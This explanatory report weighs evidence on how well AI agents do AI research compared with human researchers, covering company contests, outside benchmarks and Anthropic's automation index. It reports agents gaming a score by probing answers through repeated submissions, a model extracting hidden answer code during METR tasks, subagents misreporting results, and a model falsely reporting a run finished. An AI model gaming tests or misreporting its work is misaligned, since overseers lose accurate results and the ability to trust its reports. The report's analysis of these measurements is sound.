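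The score, called "performance gap recovered", is (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*), where *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *C* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *S* is the strong model's accuracy with the method being tested. If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, the researchers' score of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and the agents' score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

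Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* how they arrived at the two scores. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

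The tasks also differed, since the researchers adjusted existing methods whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents received the code for the researchers' methods, so they started with the results of that week's work. A fairer test would have given two other researchers the same code and another five days to come up with their own ideas.

The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some abused this. An agent could change its answer to one question, resubmit, and learn the correct answer from whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

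Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company caught and disqualified the entries that gamed the test. But agents that don't game the test can still find a method that suits one set of questions, so results on other data are better evidence. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made the strong model worse at coding. The best method therefore seems to be a real improvement, though a smaller one on some tasks than the 0.97 score suggests.

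Anthropic had less success when it tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original contest, so Anthropic may not have tried the 0.97 method at that scale. The researchers suspect that their way of asking Sonnet 4 for its preferences, the only one they tried, was too simple.

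People also influenced the agents' score. Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful thing a person did. Besides choosing the problem and the scoring, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored below 0.69, a little less than three times the human baseline. A sentence or two of human guidance per agent may therefore have accounted for more than a quarter of the gap.

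### Choosing the next research step

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a good direction on its own. The test, mentioned earlier, used sessions from January to March 2026 in which the company's researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The models being tested saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better.

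Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about 8 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison of judgment, because it picked moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. That selection would favor Claude even if its judgment were only as good as the researcher's. If Anthropic had instead collected Claude's wrong turns and asked researchers what they would have done, the researchers would probably have done better. Anthropic could find out how much of the 64% comes from the choice of moments by having other researchers suggest a next step at the same 129 moments.

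Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, to check whether the judge simply preferred Claude's answers. The models succeeded in about 20% of these cases, so the judge did not always favor Claude, but it may still have had a smaller bias.

Together, the two results allow a rough estimate of how often Claude's suggestion would be the better one overall. If *p* is the share of moments at which researchers choose badly, that would happen in 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of all cases. This reaches one half only when *p* is 0.30/0.44, or about 68%. If researchers choose badly a tenth of the time, which seems more realistic, Claude's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time.

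This calculation is imprecise. The 20% is for the models Anthropic tested, not specifically for Mythos Preview. The margin of error on the 64% alone means the break-even point could be from about 57% to 84%. But it would be surprising if researchers at a leading AI company went wrong at more than half of such moments.

Claude could also win half the time and still be more or less useful than the researchers, because a wrong turn can waste a week while a slightly worse step may waste an hour. If one moment in ten is a wrong turn, always following Claude would help overall only if the choice mattered about 19 times as much at those moments as at the others. But a researcher who could tell which of two suggestions was better would benefit from Claude's at many of her wrong turns and could ignore it the rest of the time. The test doesn't show whether researchers can make that judgment.

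### Correcting bad behavior in small models

Anthropic's largest test also had the most unequal conditions for agents and staff. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small models. One was deception, where a model answers a question correctly when asked plainly but falsely under pressure, for example when a user offers it a tip for a different answer.

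Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the small model with it for about half an hour, receive a score, and share the result with the other agents. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

On each benchmark, a method's score is the fraction of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that the method closes: (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score). Each behavior had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 60% on another and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is 0.5. Chen and colleagues also disqualified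 any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The 28 people in the contest came from a pool of experts recruited by Surge AI. They averaged two and a half years of experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviors. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and describe it in a web form. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors.

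The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. But the scoring system puts untested ideas at a disadvantage, because an idea that fails on one benchmark gets no credit for the others. An agent that scored zero could find the benchmark it had failed and try again half an hour later, while the people never saw a score. The best human proposal on deception described its settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no chance to tune them.

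For this reason, Anthropic and the researchers treat the result as support for a division of labor rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. If random variation typically moves a score by 5 points, the highest of 150 equally good methods will come out about 13 points too high.

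Anthropic's presentation of the deception results makes the agents' lead look even larger, because it compares the agents' best methods with the researchers' average. The agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. The same page says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed about 60% to 70% of the gap. The two also shared a core idea, training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly.

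The time agents took to overtake the people may be more informative than the final gap. On the four behaviors where a human idea earned a valid score above zero, they needed 8.6 hours on average. If a run of 150 attempts lasted the full 48 hours, the agents needed about 27 attempts to beat the best of roughly four human ideas. A researcher's untested idea therefore seems considerably better than a typical early attempt by an agent, but the agents can make many more attempts. Chen and colleagues estimated that running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computing power for training, and paid the people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

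They also tested whether human ideas could help the agents by comparing 30 runs that started from one of the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no measurable difference, perhaps because the agents in both groups had read the literature those ideas drew on. By contrast, suggestions from people had helped a great deal in the weak-to-strong contest, where they were meant to keep the agents from all doing the same thing. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, the agents returned to similar methods within about 20 attempts.

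The agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen, for all ten behaviors, so luck doesn't explain all of their success. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at frontier developers might have had more time, resources and reason to develop good ideas than the people the agents beat.

A further experiment comes closer to a comparison with Anthropic's own staff. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to perfect behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was working toward the same score Anthropic used to compare the two models, while the company's staff had to prepare a model for the public and consider far more than the ten kinds of behavior the score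 covered.

### A fixed goal and a cheap score

The agents led by the most when someone had already set the goal and a program could score each attempt within minutes or hours. Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation". When Claude had to suggest a next step without trying anything, it usually lost to researchers who had chosen well.

Designing a good score is itself research, and people did most of it. Chen and colleagues showed how much the choice of score matters by having agents improve a model's resistance to hidden instructions using one benchmark instead of several. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, and an agent that saw only this result would have no reason to look for a better method. But on two other benchmarks for the same weakness, the method closed only 2% of the gap on one and made the model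 12% worse on the other.

Much of a researcher's work has no score, and Anthropic's staff have found Claude much less reliable at that work. In one session described in the Mythos Preview system card, the model reported that a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, even though it had passed nearly all the company's research tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5. Outsiders can't easily check these judgments by the company's own staff, but the judgments are based on a wider range of work than the contests are.

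The lack of a score can also be dangerous in safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many important tasks are vague and hard to supervise. Agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer might then wrongly believe its next model is safe. The contests can't show how likely this is, because Anthropic picked problems where a bad method would usually get a bad score.

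Even a reliable score is less useful if it takes a long time to get. Chen and colleagues expect some kinds of bad behavior to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a fix could take many long runs. Done one after another, 150 half-hour training runs take about three days, while 150 week-long runs would take almost three years.

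## Outside studies that compare agents with human researchers

Outside researchers have found, much as Anthropic did in its contests, that agents do well when a program can score each attempt, especially when both agents and people have little time. In 2026, a Princeton-led group gave agents two open research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers.

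There are only a few such studies, and the best-known ones used models that are now about two years old.

### Short and long time budgets

In November 2024, METR published RE-Bench, which compares agents with people on seven research engineering problems. The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The agents outperformed the experts when both had little time but fell behind when both had more.

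OpenAI found the same pattern on longer tasks. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. OpenAI built the test, but the papers are public and the people it hired for comparison were not its staff.

Each paper has a detailed checklist, which OpenAI wrote with one of the paper's authors. A model judge marks each item as passed or failed, and the more important parts of the paper count for more. If three parts count for 50%, 30% and 20%, an agent that completes the second part and half of the third scores 40%. Agents can't see the checklist, so they get no score while they work, unlike on most RE-Bench problems.

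The eight people in the comparison had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They worked on four of the papers, with three attempts at each, and chose papers they felt confident about. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

OpenAI's o1 model was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour. The human researchers started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after about 24 hours. On the three papers with a full set of human results, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because their score comes from the best of three attempts and o1's is an average.

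METR (2026) explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. Suppose an agent can quickly pick every apple it can reach from the ground, while a person is slower but can climb the tree. The agent will be ahead after ten minutes and behind after a day. Running the agent for longer won't help much, because it has already picked the apples it can reach.

It's unclear whether the pattern on these two tests still holds. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review, found no later results for PaperBench or for the tests on which agents led only when time was short. Newer models have attempted similar problems, though.

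### Speeding up a small language model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In July 2026, METR used the contest to ask how much a company could spend on an agent before hiring people would have been the better choice.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors said that six of their improvements had taken them about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total. METR also had a model estimate the effort behind the other contributions. METR settled on an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

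It then gave six models up to $10,000 each for model use and computing power, starting from a version of the code that people had already improved many times. Claude Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their code. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have made the code about 4% faster.

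METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Below those amounts, the agent was better value than a person. The figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000.

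METR probably underestimated the cost of the human work, because it left out most of the time people spent on background reading and discussion. It also counted the agents' computing power but not the contributors', which was small. Both choices make the agents look worse. On the other hand, the agents would look better if OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on this contest, and neither company has disclosed whether it does.

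The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's reorganization of how the program loads its data. But he described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs", meaning small adjustments that are unlikely to help anyone train a different model.

In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect tested more models for longer on a variant of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The 18 models started from code that needed 3,290 steps. The latest record claimed by a human is 2,600 steps. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up how people had reduced the number of steps.

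| Model | Steps needed in its best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after one day and doubled that over roughly the next week. By contrast, o1 stopped improving after an hour on PaperBench. Newer agents may therefore use long time budgets much better than the early studies suggest, at least when they get a score for each attempt.

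These are the models' best runs, and Prime Intellect warns that results vary a lot from one run to the next. It also didn't measure how long people took to reach 2,600 steps, so the study doesn't show whether the agents were faster or cheaper than people. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method. Most tried similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully, for example by repeating borderline experiments and retrying ideas that had failed with an earlier version of the code.

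### Two unpublished research questions

The contests so far all had a fixed goal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents do when they have to decide for themselves what would answer a question.

One way to compare agents with human researchers is to submit papers written by agents to academic conferences. But reviewers are overworked and often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a one-in-ten chance of being accepted, a developer that submits 30 can expect about three acceptances.

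Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The researchers who had spent months on each question graded the agents' work as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this method "shadow evaluation".

The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's internal weights. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to predict which patients will need intensive care. If the hospital starts recording patients' body weight in pounds, the data will change but the predictions may be just as good. If it starts treating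 a new kind of patient, the predictions may get much worse. A good detector would raise an alarm only if the predictions got worse, without waiting to find out what happened to the patients.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It also had $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for computing power, and full internet access. The original authors helped set these budgets so that they would be large enough for real progress.

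#### What the agents did well

The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their rented hardware, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The agents did better than most of the researchers' collaborators had expected. Before the results came in, nine of the 11 who answered had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

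The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, and found a few minor results interesting. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Subagents did misreport results five times, but the main agent caught it each time.

#### Why the authors rejected the papers

On a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"), the personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1.

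David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand, and it trained the model on a small amount of data without explaining why that was enough. One of its measures might have been circular. The agent set out to change a model's personality through its weights, but it didn't show that this worked better than the existing method of adjusting the model's activity as it runs.

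Viet Nguyen's main objection to the detector paper was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The agent's alternative detector beat two published methods, but only on data that the agent had artificially altered. On data that had changed in the real world, the detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

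Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they were over its page limit.

#### Where the agents went wrong

The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. They tested their most ambitious ideas first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agent working on personality had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five.

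The agents then made poor use of criticism. They could have a separate copy of the model review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments or start again.

Both agents also stopped early, with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers. The same thing happened in other studies. METR had to prompt its agents to keep working on NanoGPT, and most of the models on PaperBench often quit before their time was up.

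Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset that had changed in the real world, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

#### How much the rejections show

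Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written both, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They acknowledge this, and they released the reviews and most of the agents' records so that others can check their interpretation. The scores, 1 and 2 out of 6, are low enough that a somewhat more lenient reviewer would probably still have rejected both papers.

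A more serious limitation is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had months and used far more computing power. Good researchers might also have failed to produce a publishable paper in under a week. The study is good evidence that these agents couldn't do the work on their own, but it doesn't show how they compare with people given the same amount of time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents didn't use all the time they had.

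The result also matters less if Favaro and Clark are right that AI advances mostly through incremental work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the research at frontier developers is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score. If most of it is the second kind, agents could speed up AI development a great deal without being able to write a good NeurIPS paper.

### Judging ideas before and after the work

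The agents' first ideas impressed the original authors, but the finished papers did not. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an earlier pair of studies with a similar result. Reviewers in those studies rated a language model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, the model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished projects based on human ideas. A test that measures only how good an agent's proposal sounds may therefore overestimate how useful the proposal is.

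*TasteVal* (October 2026) compares how well AI systems and people choose and interpret experiments. Its 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. At least two people then attempted each task, with the same time and computing power.

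Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for all the human researchers so that differences in programming skill wouldn't decide who did best. The researchers weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The expert score for each task is the best human attempt, which is a harder standard than the average. But some tasks had only two attempts, so the score may still be well below what the best researchers could do.

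### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same agent software.

| How METR counted cheating | Task length at which the model succeeds half the time | 95% confidence interval |
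|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

An example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts four tasks that would each take a skilled person 20 hours. It solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on two. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 25%, so the model's 50% time horizon is probably below 20 hours. Counting it as success gives 75%, so the horizon is probably above 20 hours. Excluding the two tasks on which the model cheated gives 50%, but from only two results.

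None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting all cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as success would be worse for most purposes, because a company that needs a working program gains nothing from a model that copies the answers to a test. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

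METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach "Critical", the highest self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, especially since the same model failed at the detector question a few weeks later. But it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements, and it is little help in estimating how much the model could speed up research while people remain in charge.

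### How outside studies differ from company reports

Outside studies and company reports differ in ways that can make agents look better or worse, even if both are careful.

| | Outside studies | Company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tasks | The evaluators, from public contests and from published or unpublished papers | The company, often from its own past work |
| Who the people are | Outside experts, or the authors of the original work | Mostly the company's own staff |
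| How well they know the code | PaperBench participants wrote it from scratch, while NanoGPT contributors had months of practice | Usually very well |
| Time for people | 8 hours in RE-Bench, 48 hours in PaperBench, months for the authors in Kirgis and colleagues | About a week in Anthropic's weak-to-strong contest, hours or days for the bugs in OpenAI's debugging test |
| Budget for agents | Up to $10,000 over five days at METR, eight GPUs for more than a week at Prime Intellect | About $18,000 over five days in the weak-to-strong contest, less than a day on one GPU in OpenAI's NanoGPT test |
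| Model version | Mostly public models | The newest models, sometimes before release |
| Scoring | Automatic scores, checklists or expert reviews | Automatic scores, model judges or staff opinion |
| Whether they publish failures | Often, with reviews or full records of the runs | Some low scores, but rarely the tasks or full records |

Outside studies usually underestimate a company's current agents because they test older models. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8. In Prime Intellect's test, that model closed less than half as much of the gap as Fable 5 did. They left out Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report doesn't apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using in March.

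The delay is sometimes short. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that METR carried out with the developer.

Outsiders also have less practice at getting the best results from a model. On PaperBench, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when OpenAI changed its instructions and stopped it from quitting early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the same changes, so a setup that suits one model can lower another's score. A bug in the software that Kirgis and colleagues used crashed Claude's sessions 14 times in one run and five times in the other. They doubt that the bug affected the outcome, because both runs failed in similar ways.

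**Choice of tasks.** Companies can choose problems that suit agents, as Anthropic says it did for the weak-to-strong contest. Results also depend on the starting point. Mythos Preview made Anthropic's test script 52 times as fast, whereas Opus 4.8 made the NanoGPT code 1.5% faster. The models were different, but much of the gap is probably because people had already spent almost two years improving the NanoGPT code.

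Companies sometimes choose tasks that don't favor their agents. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, for example, contained only problems that had delayed OpenAI's own teams. Outsiders can also choose tasks that agents are likely to fail, and Kirgis and colleagues deliberately chose the kind of work that earlier tests had left out.

Agents look worse next to people who know the code. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in two hours. An engineer who wrote the program might need one hour, while a newcomer who has to read it first might need six. The agent is half as fast as the engineer and three times as fast as the newcomer. Company staff are therefore harder to beat than hired experts, if the staff work under the same conditions as the agents. Short time limits make agents look better, because people spend their first hours learning about the task.

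**Computing budgets.** A larger budget usually helps the agents, and companies have far more computing power than most outsiders, but they don't always use it in their tests. Prime Intellect points out that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol one GPU for less than a day on NanoGPT, and that Anthropic's equivalent test doesn't use GPUs. If Prime Intellect had stopped its own test after a day, it would have recorded only half of Fable 5's progress.

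**Scoring.** A fixed score favors agents, as in Anthropic's contests, and they can cheat to raise it. Expert reviewers are harder to fool, but they may be biased against work they know came from an AI.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Without a record of similar projects that failed, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the result was typical.

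### Which company figures have an outside counterpart

Outside researchers have come closest to repeating Anthropic's test of speeding up training code. Like that test, RE-Bench and the two NanoGPT studies measure how much agents can improve a program when given a clear goal, and they confirm that newer models are much better at this.

Several other company figures have a partial counterpart:

- Public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro resemble OpenAI's pull request tests, but they don't use OpenAI's code.
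- METR's 2025 trial checked developers' estimates of their own speed, but not at a frontier developer.
- Kirgis and colleagues and *TasteVal* examine the kind of judgment that Anthropic tested by asking Claude for the next research step.
- Researchers have estimated AI's share of the code on GitHub, but they can't use the same method on a company's private code.

Outside studies contain no figures comparable to the number of workdays that OpenAI's agents complete, how often its staff have to intervene, or the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic. Each of these figures describes work inside one company, so an outsider would need that company's records to reproduce it.

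## Measures of how much research work agents carry out

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day its research staff worked, and announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

Anthropic and OpenAI now give agents a large part of their daily research work. But Anthropic's 26% figure depends on how the company distinguishes helping from leading, and Claude classified each kind of work. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures how long agents run, regardless of what they achieve. Success rates are more informative, and OpenAI's show that agents still often need help with tasks of four to eight hours.

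### How Anthropic built its index

The 26% comes from the R&D Automation Index, one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two measure how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal work records for July 2026, including Slack messages. The company sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. For example, a broad category might be keeping training runs healthy, and two detailed categories within it might be watching for crashes and restarting failed runs. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and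 a separate Claude judge assigned a level on Epoch AI's scale.

Epoch AI wrote the scale to record its own impressions of how far current AI could automate each task on its list. Anthropic uses the scale to rate what happens inside one company.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Under 10% for AL0, AL1 and AL2 together |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | |
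| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything | |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and fits the parts together | About 64% or slightly more |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| AL5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

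The AL3 figure is a subtraction, since Anthropic says that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why an experiment failed. Claude is collaborating if she asks it to plot the errors, studies the plot herself, asks for a second test and works out what the two results mean. Claude is leading if she asks it why the experiment failed, and it makes the plot, runs the second test and gives her an explanation to check. Claude may have written all the code in both cases. At AL5, according to Mint, Claude would also have to notice the problem and put the solution into use without her.

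To turn ratings into a percentage of "work", a company also has to decide how much each category counts. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, Claude would be leading in about 98 of them. Suppose staff format results 50 times a month, taking half an hour each time, and design experiments five times a month, taking 15 hours each time. If Claude leads the formatting but only collaborates on the design, it leads one of the two categories (50%), 50 of the 55 tasks (91%) and 25 of the 100 hours (25%). None of these weightings reflects how much a task matters for developing the next model.

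The type of research agents do also matters, because faster safety research may reduce risks that faster capability research increases. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D. Agents therefore seem to devote a larger share of their computing power to safety than the rest of the company's research does. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability.

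Some press reports make the result sound simpler than it is. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes more than a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D as "driven by its Claude chatbot", which could suggest that people have no part in it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* stresses that Anthropic isn't claiming Claude can build its successor on its own.

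### Why the share rose so fast

The share of categories at one level can jump even if Claude's contribution grows slowly. Suppose that Claude did 45% of the steps in 25 of 100 equally important categories in February and 55% in August, while its share in the other 75 stayed the same, at half or less. If leading means doing more than half the steps, the share of categories that Claude leads has risen from 0 to 25%, but its contribution to the work as a whole has grown by only 2.5 percentage points.

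An average level would have changed less sharply. If all the work below AL3 in August was at AL2, Anthropic's average was about 3.2. If 90% of the work was already at AL3 in February and the rest was at AL2, the average then was 2.9. The February split is hypothetical, but it shows how the average can change little while the share of work above one boundary changes a lot. Averaging also treats the step from AL3 to AL4 as equal to the step from AL2 to AL3, which nobody has shown.

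Conversely, Claude could become much more useful within AL3, say by making half as many mistakes, without any category moving to AL4.

Epoch AI reduced this problem in its list by splitting any task whose parts it expected AI to take over at very different times. But AI can still take over several narrow categories at about the same time if they depend on the same ability. For example, an agent that learns to recover from its own coding errors will get better at dozens of research tasks at once. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview between the two readings, so the new model may have moved many categories past the threshold within a few weeks.

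The February figure is also less certain than the August one. Anthropic built its list from July's records, so it presumably rated February's work using categories from five months later. The list would omit work that people had stopped doing by July and include new kinds of work that staff took on because they had agents.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share of tasks at AL4 was 1% in February and keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 90% in late 2027. If it follows an S-curve, in which the odds of a task being at AL4 (the AL4 share divided by the rest) grow by a constant factor each month, it will reach 90% around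 February 2027.

Neither calculation gives a date for full autonomy, because nothing was at AL5 in August and so there is no trend in that level to extend. But METR saw some signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly. A second measurement with the same task list and judge would be better evidence of the trend than the comparison with February. In the November statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish promised a separate report within weeks on the speed of AI progress at the company.

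### Claude's ratings of its own work

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work, according to Business Today. Claude might favor its own work, for example by classifying a researcher's detailed instructions as a "high-level request". The distinction between AL3 and AL4 is vague enough to allow this, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

The February figure is somewhat reassuring about the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge wrongly promotes one in ten AL3 categories to AL4 and wrongly demotes one in ten AL4 categories to AL3. If Claude really led 20% of the work and collaborated on the rest, the index would be 26%, made up of 18% that the judge rated correctly and 8% that it wrongly promoted. But the same judge would have reported about 10% in February even if Claude had led none of the work. Anthropic's figure was below 1%, so the judge must have wrongly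 promoted fewer than one in ten AL3 categories that month. It may have made more mistakes in August, when more of the work was probably close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4.

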